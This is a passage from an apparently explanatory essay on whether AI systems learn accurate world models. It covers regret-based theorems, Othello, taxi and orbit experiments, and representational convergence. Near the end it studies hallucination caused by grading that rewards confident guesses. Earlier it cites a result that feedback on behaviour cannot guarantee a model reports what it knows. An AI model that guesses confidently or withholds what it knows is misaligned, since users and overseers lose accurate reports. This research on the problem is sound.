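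For example, if σ₀² = 0.01, σ₁² = 0.41 and ε = 0.05, the additional tasks have to make up more than a tenth of the mix. A small amount of post-training can therefore restore a distinction if it directly targets that distinction, while a large amount of training on other things may not restore it.

Dalla Riva tried this on the brackets in Lisp, a programming language in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. He trained models on Lisp code with the brackets removed from some of it, and varied the fraction that kept them. Nobody told the models which code was valid. He then measured how much better they predicted properly bracketed code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was about zero (−0.002) when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did. When he let a population of training recipes compete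 on this measure for 25 generations, the average fraction of bracketed code rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

The brackets experiment shows less than its role in the theory suggests. The models that failed had been trained to predict text with no brackets in it, and putting the brackets back fixed the failure. This is good evidence that a model can learn a structural distinction without anyone labelling examples of it, but the training isn't much like the post-training of a commercial system, where raters or programs score whole answers. A companion experiment used labels stating whether each piece of code was balanced. The models' loss on the label fell from 25.6 to 0.19 as the share of labelled code rose from zero to 100%, but this only tested them on what they had been directly taught.

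The guarantee that new tasks can split states but never merge them also depends on continuing to train on the old tasks. If a developer stops training on the original text altogether, the model may lose the old distinctions. Dalla Riva notes that more post-training can also make a model worse at what its developers care about if the added tasks reward a poor substitute for it. His proofs describe the best possible predictor, which real training may not find. They also cover only what a model can tell apart, so a model could make every distinction they require and still be dishonest or badly calibrated.

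### What developers gain by choosing the tasks

Because developers choose the tasks, they can improve a system's beliefs without inspecting them. For example, many vaccines spoil if they freeze or get too warm. If a refrigerator monitoring system only has to raise an alarm when the vaccines are in danger, it can treat "too cold" and "too warm" as the same state, just as Hoffman's players confuse scarcity with glut, and its alarms could still be right every time. If the developers also ask it to adjust the thermostat, it has to tell the two apart. If they ask it to order spare parts, it has to distinguish a broken compressor from a door left open.

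For each task, the developers have to judge only whether the system did the job well, which is often easier than judging what it believes. So a wide range of tasks makes *incentive* more plausible, and the guidance argument needs less direct *checking* of beliefs. Some checking is still necessary, because somebody has to score the tasks correctly. If the staff can't tell a good repair order from a bad one, adding repair orders to the tasks won't teach the system anything about compressors.

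Adding different tasks helps more than adding examples of the same task. After another million alarms, the organisms would still not distinguish the two kinds of danger, but a modest number of thermostat adjustments would teach them to, if those adjustments carry enough weight in training. The developers also have to think of the distinction, or at least of a task that depends on it. But a broad enough range of tasks will cover many distinctions that nobody thought of, which gives *generalisation* some support, and there are proofs that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate model of its environment. This support doesn't extend to beliefs about facts that affect none of the tasks.

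All of this requires one set of internal representations to serve every task. A company might instead train a separate copy of its model for each job, such as raising alarms, running the thermostat or managing spare parts. Each copy would then face a narrow range of tasks, and Dalla Riva points out that Hoffman's result applies to such systems one task at a time. The company could truthfully say that its products handle many kinds of work, but the copy that raises alarms still couldn't tell a frozen vaccine from a warm one.

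## Theorems on what a successful agent must know

Simulated creatures that face many tasks come to distinguish more of what matters to them, but a simulation can't show that every successful agent must do so. Some recent theorems come closer to showing this. They imply that if an agent does well across a very wide range of situations, its choices contain an approximately correct model of its environment, however the agent was trained.

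A decision about an umbrella shows why this might be so. Suppose that getting wet lowers an agent's utility by 1, carrying an umbrella lowers it by c, and the true chance of rain is 0.3. Going without an umbrella has an expected loss of 0.3, so carrying one is worthwhile only if c is below 0.3. An agent that believes the chance is 0.6 carries one whenever c is below 0.6. If c is 0.1 or 0.8, it still chooses correctly, because both estimates lead to the same choice. It chooses wrongly only when c is between 0.3 and 0.6. If c is 0.5, for example, it gives up 0.5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.3, so its expected utility is 0.2 lower than if it had left the umbrella at home.

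Decision theorists call this shortfall from the best possible expected result *regret*. As c rises toward 0.6, the agent's regret rises toward 0.3, the size of the error in its belief. The same is true of any other error, so if an agent's regret is at most 0.05 for every value of c, its belief is within 0.05 of the truth. An observer can also learn what the agent believes by raising c slowly and noting the value at which it stops carrying the umbrella.

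Both inferences require a wide range of costs. If c always lies between 0.05 and 0.25, agents that believe 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 behave identically. An agent with a false belief can also do well on average. If all costs from 0 to 1 are equally common, the agent that believes 0.6 has an average regret of 0.045, on top of the 0.255 that even a perfectly informed agent loses, and an agent that believes 0.4 has an average regret of only 0.005.

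### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, keep the costs fixed and vary the environment instead. They describe the environment with a causal model, which specifies what directly affects each variable and with what probabilities. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility (a score for how well things turned out). They assume the decision doesn't affect any of the other variables that the utility depends on, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain.

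Someone then changes the environment by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or reversing it. The change can also be a mixture, in which a random device picks one of several changes. The agent is told what the change is but gets no further training. Knowing the change makes the problem easier, so an agent that has to discover it needs at least as much knowledge.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret after every such change, its choices determine the causal model of everything that affects the utility. If its regret is small but not zero, its choices determine an approximate model. The errors in this model grow in proportion to the regret, and it may leave out weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret choices after any of these changes.

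The proof uses mixtures to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the penalty for carrying the umbrella is 0.5, so that on an ordinary day the right choice is to leave it at home. A machine then makes it rain with probability r and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of rain is now r + (1 − r) × 0.3, which reaches 0.5 when r is 2/7. An agent with zero regret starts carrying the umbrella at exactly that point, so an observer who sees it switch at 2/7 can calculate that the ordinary chance of rain is 0.3. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching points, for changes to all the variables, determine every probability and causal link in the model.

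The model has to be causal because correlations alone don't determine how to respond to a change. Suppose the agent can see a barometer, which usually falls before rain. On ordinary days, the agent needs to know only how often rain follows a low reading. But if someone jams the needle at "low", an agent that knows only this will carry an umbrella every day. To handle both the jammed needle and a real fall in pressure, the agent has to treat the reading as an effect of the pressure, not as a cause of the rain.

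A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the result by working backwards from the agent's utility. An agent that keeps its utility high despite disturbances must know how the immediate causes of that utility affect it, how other variables affect those causes, and so on up the chain, including variables the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

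Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment. This excludes most robots, but they expected that the restriction could be lifted. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as an industrial robot that moves around a plant and transforms products.

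For the guidance argument, this theorem is the strongest support so far for the indirect version of *incentive*, the claim that a system can't succeed without accuracy. But it assumes that the agent succeeds after every change of the kinds described, to every variable in the environment, including infinitely many mixtures of those changes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to have a less complete model. The theorem doesn't cover variables that have no effect on the utility, so Plantinga's Paul could have zero regret and still believe in witches. It also fails in a few finely balanced environments where a variable does affect the utility, for example because the variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

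The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that data on how often two things occur together usually fits "X causes Y" as well as it fits "Y causes X". No training method can use this data to produce an agent that handles changes to both X and Y unless something else determines the direction. The theorem therefore implies that if developers' data doesn't determine the causal structure, their system will fail after some changes, however well it does before them.

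### Reaching distant goals

A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has finitely many states, and taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of those probabilities. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's probability of reaching any goal up to depth n is at least 90 per cent of the best possible agent's.

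If P is the true probability of some transition, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 1,001. Even for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.065 at depth 1,001.

For example, suppose a robot pushes a sticking door, which opens on 30 per cent of pushes and then swings shut. The robot's goal is to push it 100 times and achieve one of two results, "it opened at most r times" or "it opened more than r times", and its first action commits it to one of them. An optimal robot chooses "more than r" when r is below 30 and "at most r" when r is 30 or higher, so the value of r at which it switches reveals the probability that the door opens.

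A robot that believes the door opens 60 per cent of the time would switch at r = 60. At r = 45 it would choose "more than 45", which happens about once in 2,000 attempts, although the other bet would almost certainly win. Long goals are so demanding because repetition turns a moderate error about one push into almost complete failure. With only 10 pushes, a robot that believes 35 per cent makes exactly the same bets as one that believes 30 per cent. With 1,000 pushes, the robot that believes 35 per cent bets on "more than 325" and wins about 4 per cent of the time.

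The bound is less informative about rare events. If a push breaks the door with probability 0.001, the bound on the estimate's error at depth 1,001 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.0015, so even an estimate of zero satisfies it. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited goals or an imperfect record may not need to learn about rare transitions. These may matter most to a developer, since serious accidents are usually rare.

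The theorem has an exception for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal at goals it must reach immediately after its first action, but has no guaranteed success at longer ones, nobody can infer any limits on the transition probabilities from its choices. Such an agent may only need to know which action is most likely to work. For example, it would choose the left door over the right one whether the doors open 30 and 20 per cent of the time or 90 and 80 per cent.

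The umbrella agent also looks only one step ahead, yet its choices reveal what it believes. This is because the umbrella's cost varies, so the agent has to weigh the chance of rain against many different costs. The one-step goals in the theorem, by contrast, are either reached or missed. So an agent that looks only one step ahead still has to know probabilities if the stakes of its tasks vary enough.

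Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach longer goals. This suggests that the conclusion can hold approximately for real agents that aren't competent at everything. However, an environment with 20 states is far simpler than anything a commercial system faces.

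The agent in this theorem needs less causal knowledge than the agent in the earlier one. If one variable affects another within a single time step, an agent can plan for any goal by knowing how often each combination of their values occurs, without knowing which variable is the cause. It needs to know the causal direction only if someone may interfere with one of the variables. An agent that can handle new goals may therefore still fail in new environments.

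### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumed that the agent never chooses at random and sees the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the door's two bets always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about the door.

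Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot has to choose between making the door open once and making it stay shut several times in a row. An optimal robot prefers the goal of three shuts in a row to one opening, because 0.7³ is 0.343, which is more than 0.3. It prefers one opening to four shuts in a row, because 0.7⁴ is about 0.24. From these two choices, an observer can calculate that the door opens between 27.5 and 31.8 per cent of the time. The theorem is therefore easier to apply, since an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original statement required.

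The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This seems to mean that an agent must know a world it can't see. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require very little of the agent. They have no time limit, so the agent can reach them by moving at random. Its only real decision is the first one, which needs only some arithmetic about the transition probability. He thinks a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

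The goals in this version also refer to the true states of the environment. Cifuentes notes that if they referred only to the agent's observations, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying states. This matters for checking because developers can reward only what they can observe. If an agent running a vaccine refrigerator is rewarded according to the thermometer's reading, it has to know what affects the reading, which isn't always what affects the vaccines. Even an agent with an accurate model may not report it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty.

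### From recoverable information to belief

Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what it knows. An observer could get the same estimate of 30 per cent from a printed table of the right first moves for the door game, but few people would say that the table believes anything about doors.

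The comparison with a table is less convincing for an agent that can handle every goal. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical table could list the right move for each one. A system of manageable size must work out its answers from something more compact, and stored estimates of the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This makes it plausible that the agent has beliefs about the environment in the sense used here, though the theorems don't prove that it does.

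They also take the agent's goal as given, which leaves room for a false belief. Suppose an agent gives getting wet twice as much weight as its developers' scoring does, and believes the chance of rain is 0.15 when it is really 0.3. It carries an umbrella whenever c is below 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, so by the developers' scoring it has zero regret for every value of c. An observer who assumed that the agent shared the developers' scoring would wrongly infer from its choices that it believes the chance of rain is 0.3.

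This is the problem of Paul and the tiger again, in which a strange desire makes up for a false belief. Varying what is at stake can separate the belief from the desire. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.3, but this agent would pay only 0.15 for it, because its dislike of getting wet doesn't affect what the ticket is worth to it, and so can't make up for the false belief. If its developers had also trained it on many such bets, it could have kept its false belief only by acquiring another strange desire to compensate.

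Richens and colleagues contrast their approach with that of the decision theorist Leonard Savage, who proved that an observer can assign beliefs and a utility function to any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality. These beliefs explain the agent's choices but needn't be true. Richens and colleagues' method recovers the real probabilities because it measures success against the real environment. They add that an observer can recover something like the agent's own model by assuming that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model. The observer then learns what the agent believes, but those beliefs may be false.

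### What success in one environment leaves open

Developers usually see a system succeed in some environments and have to guess how it will behave in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much developers can infer. They assume that the system acts as if it were maximising a known utility according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the training environment. They call the second assumption grounding.

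In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and nobody can observe which kind a patient is. Two different causal models fit the training environment perfectly. Doctors then consider using the system on patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at one level. The percentages below follow from their equations for the two models.

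| Situation | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

In training, a system with either model correctly chooses B. On the second drug, one system still chooses B and the other switches to A. The models agree about the two kinds of patient whose blood pressure was already at that level. They disagree about some of the others, because the training environment never showed how those patients respond at that level. At most one of the models can be true, but both are grounded, so no amount of training in the same environment would favour the true one.

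This doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, which assumes that the agent also succeeds when someone sets the blood pressure to a fixed value. It shows that a developer who has checked every prediction in the training environment and found no errors still needs separate evidence that the system is right about what would happen if something changed.

A system's past behaviour sometimes rules out a decision in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this, which depends partly on how common the new circumstances were in training. If nearly all the patients had already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces, the two models could not have disagreed much. Success in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But if the system learns only that something about some of the variables has changed, but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any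 decision.

Their results become weaker if the system's goal is only roughly what its developers think it is. For example, it might have learned to pursue its own idea of a patient's health, which usually matches the test result used for scoring. Bellot and colleagues show that if this idea and the test result are closely related, developers can still use the system's past behaviour to narrow down what it will do, though less precisely. If nothing is known about how they are related, past behaviour doesn't narrow it down at all.

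Some beliefs remain hidden even when the goal is known. Bellot and colleagues consider whether a system believes that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients in one group have good outcomes. The system might believe that these same patients would have done up to 60 percentage points worse in the other group, up to 40 points better, or equally well. All of these beliefs are compatible with everything the system does in the training environment, so developers can't find out which one it holds by watching it there.

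## Models that predict well from a wrong picture of the world

Bellot and colleagues' medical systems are hypothetical. To find out whether real networks form wrong pictures of their environment, researchers have trained some on worlds whose rules the researchers know completely: a board game, a street map and simulated solar systems. They trained the networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, as developers do when pretraining a language model.

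### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know the colours of discs all over the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, recorded only as the square where each disc was placed. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, the other from roughly 110,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, against 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when they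 removed from the training data all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

The researchers then examined the network's internal activity with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from that activity, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares for the network trained on random games and 9.4 per cent for the one trained on championship games. For an untrained network the figure was about 25 per cent, so most of the information came from training.

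Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activity, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later found that such probes work on the same network if they look for whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then let the network continue. Its predictions changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal ones left out), compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. For boards that can't arise in legal play, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The representation therefore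 meets Herrmann and Levinstein's *use* criterion for belief, as well as being mostly accurate.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven models had learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar.

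### Directions from an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used records of taxi rides to create lists of directions through Manhattan, such as "east, north, north". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

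All three networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. Nearly 100 per cent of the next turns they predicted were legal, and at least 96 per cent of their complete routes were valid. On trips that weren't in its training data, the first network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Probes correctly identified the current intersection from the networks' activity more than 90 per cent of the time.

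Vafa and colleagues then tried a stricter test. If two routes to the same destination reach the same intersection, the same directions should be possible from there. The shortest-route network passed this test only 10 per cent of the time, and the random-wandering network passed it 50 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that each network's directions implied. They fixed the intersections in their true positions and followed 6,400 generated routes, adding a real street wherever one fitted. When a network gave a direction in which no street ran, they added a false street, choosing the one that let the route continue for longest. Even the random-wandering network's map had streets that ran east but were labelled "north-west", and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional slips could explain these streets, they built another map from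 correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The faulty maps affected the networks' performance on routes with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with another legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were valid.

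| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-route network's training routes averaged a little under 40 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of trips would have included at least one. About a third of trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail.

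The random-wandering network's advantage seems to have come more from the variety of its training routes than from their number or the network's size. It was larger than the shortest-route network and had about 30 times as many training routes. But the network trained on simulated traffic was just as large and had ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network, and it handled detours no better than that network did. Developers who train a system only on the best examples may therefore give it a worse picture of the world than if they had included aimless ones.

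Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two Othello networks. When they replaced 10 per cent of moves with other legal moves, the network trained on random games produced a fully legal game 97 per cent of the time, while the network trained on championship games did so 5 per cent of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence that variety in the training data matters, because the championship network was trained on less than a hundredth as many games.

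### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn his law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stayed still.

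They then trained the network further, to predict the force on each planet. In Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. To see what law they implied, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, it found that the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. It found a different wrong formula for each of four other samples. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

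A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so watching the orbit doesn't reveal the force on the planet. One could object that this made the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the network the true force at two points on each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

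Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a more damaging reply in *From Kepler to Newton*. They blame much of the failure on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were close together. It never fully learned this, and in its internal map a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Because the network couldn't measure distances, it had no way to work out a law that depends on them.

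Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it came to represent Newtonian forces.

So the 2025 result no longer shows that this kind of network can't learn Newton's law from orbits. But rewarding accurate prediction wasn't enough by itself. Liu and colleagues got the network to learn the law by choosing how much of the past it could see, and they knew which law they were looking for. In a field where nobody knows the law yet, developers would find it harder to tell whether a network had learned it or had found some other way to predict accurately.

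### Why the errors survive

The three experiments differ most in how much a correct picture of the world would have improved the network's score.

| Network | Rewarded output | What a correct picture would have added to the score | Where the error showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | The next move | A great deal, since the colours of the discs determine which moves are legal | In new tasks that depend on the whole board |
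| Taxi, shortest routes | The next turn | Very little, since nearly every turn was already legal | After detours |
| Orbits | The next position | Almost nothing, since an ellipse predicts the positions | In predictions of force |

A network can score well with a shortcut, meaning a rule that works in the situations that come up in training but fails when conditions change. Once the network scores well, its remaining errors are too small or too rare for training to do much about them.

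Vafa and colleagues illustrate this in the taxi paper with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. A model that is right in nearly every position may therefore have recovered almost none of the rules, although the paper also proves that a model whose next moves are right in every possible position has recovered them completely. The theorems that low regret implies a causal model avoid this problem by assuming that the system succeeds after every change.

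Even the Othello networks relied on a shortcut, though a less serious one. In the orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello networks, then trained them further to output the whole board. The boards they produced often contained mistakes, but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real boards. We would expect this if training a network to predict moves preserves only the distinctions that help it predict them. Still, the Othello training helped one network learn to identify which player had more discs. It reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the same design without that training.

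It is less clear how far this applies to commercial language models. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 solved every simple seating puzzle it was given. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues could follow were consistent in only 21 per cent of cases. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave three models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without telling them that the values were forces. The models mostly did badly at predicting the remaining values. Much stronger models have since replaced all four. A model could also fail to recognise unlabelled numbers as forces without being wrong about gravity.

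### Do different models converge on one picture?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is more optimistic, arguing that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow larger, even when one learns from images and another from text. It proposes that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. If this is right, shortcuts should matter less as networks improve, since different networks have little reason to share the same shortcut.

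Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They then took the image's caption and found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. Finally, they counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten images. The overlap was larger for better language models.

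*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can make networks look more alike. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, and on many measures this raises the similarity scores even of unrelated representations. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 such pairs, while two with 48 have 2,304.

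To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, then repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layers. They counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling usually produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. They see this as refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it.

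Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement extends to fine detail. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbours of a car may just be the few other vehicles. With millions of images, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the average overlap between two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. They also found that the trend toward more agreement levelled off with recent language models.

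*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), published in October, argues that this fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest items are much closer together in a larger collection. It also finds that some of the trend in overall similarity remains after correction, and treats global convergence as an open question. Koepke and colleagues agree that a larger collection makes the test stricter, but they think it should be strict, because networks that really shared a representation would also agree on fine details. On present evidence, vision and language models share broad categories, but it is doubtful whether they share much more.

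Even complete agreement between networks wouldn't show that their shared picture of the world was true. Networks that learn from the same websites can pick up the same mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations alone can't determine what an internal state represents. If a state occurs whenever there is a horse, and also whenever there is a cow in the dark, it might mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or mean "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Two networks that both have this state would agree perfectly either way.

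Similarity measures could also have missed the errors in the taxi networks. These measures compare how networks arrange items, and the taxi networks' activity usually identified the right intersection. Two such networks could represent the same intersections as near each other and still both be wrong about which streets connect them.

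## Grading that rewards guessing and grading that rewards calibrated answers

The taxi and orbit networks kept their errors because training barely penalized those errors. A language model can also keep its errors when developers ask it plain factual questions and grade every answer accurately. Whether the model learns to admit ignorance depends on how many points "I don't know" earns compared with a wrong answer.

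A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The researchers trace such answers to one cause in pretraining and another in post-training.

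### Errors from clean text

Some hallucinations repeat mistakes in the training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make errors even if the text contained none. A model that wrote only true statements would have to give them higher probabilities than false ones, so anyone could use its probabilities to tell them apart. If the training text doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart, the model can't write only true ones.

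Suppose that half the statements in a sorting test are true ones from the kind of text the model learned from, and half are random false ones. Let V be the number of possible valid statements, E the number of possible false ones, and m the fraction that the model's probabilities put on the wrong side of a cut-off at 1/E. When the model writes statements of its own, its error rate is at least

2m − V/E − δ

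Here δ is the difference between how often the model writes statements it rates above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, the model could predict better just by rescaling its probabilities.

For example, if a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so m is 1/2, and δ is 0. The error rate must then be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. A model that has to name a date will actually be wrong 364 times out of 365.

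The model's probabilities in this example are exactly right for someone with no information. The falsehood appears only when the model turns them into a single date, so a hallucination needn't come from a false belief.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already given a simple estimate of how often models hallucinate arbitrary facts like birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts. This relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. A model that imitates the text will write about unfamiliar people's birthdays at about that rate, and it will have to invent the dates. The capitals of countries appear repeatedly, so the estimate predicts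 no errors about them.

Rare facts explain only some hallucinations. If they explained all of them, models would make few errors about books and articles, because many texts usually mention each one. Yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version in *Nature* of the 2025 paper, suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

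Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a list, and says "I don't know" when an answer isn't there, never hallucinates, though it would be very bad at predicting text. Post-training could in principle teach a language model to answer in a similar way.

### What a guess earns

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give it less credit than an answer with factual errors.

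Suppose a wrong answer instead loses 3 points. The guess at 20 per cent confidence scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average. At confidence p, an answer scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average, which is above zero only if p is above 75 per cent. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent.

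OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post published with the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns show what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
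| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, though it makes nearly three times as many errors. Either penalty for errors reverses the ranking. With a penalty of 3, however, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

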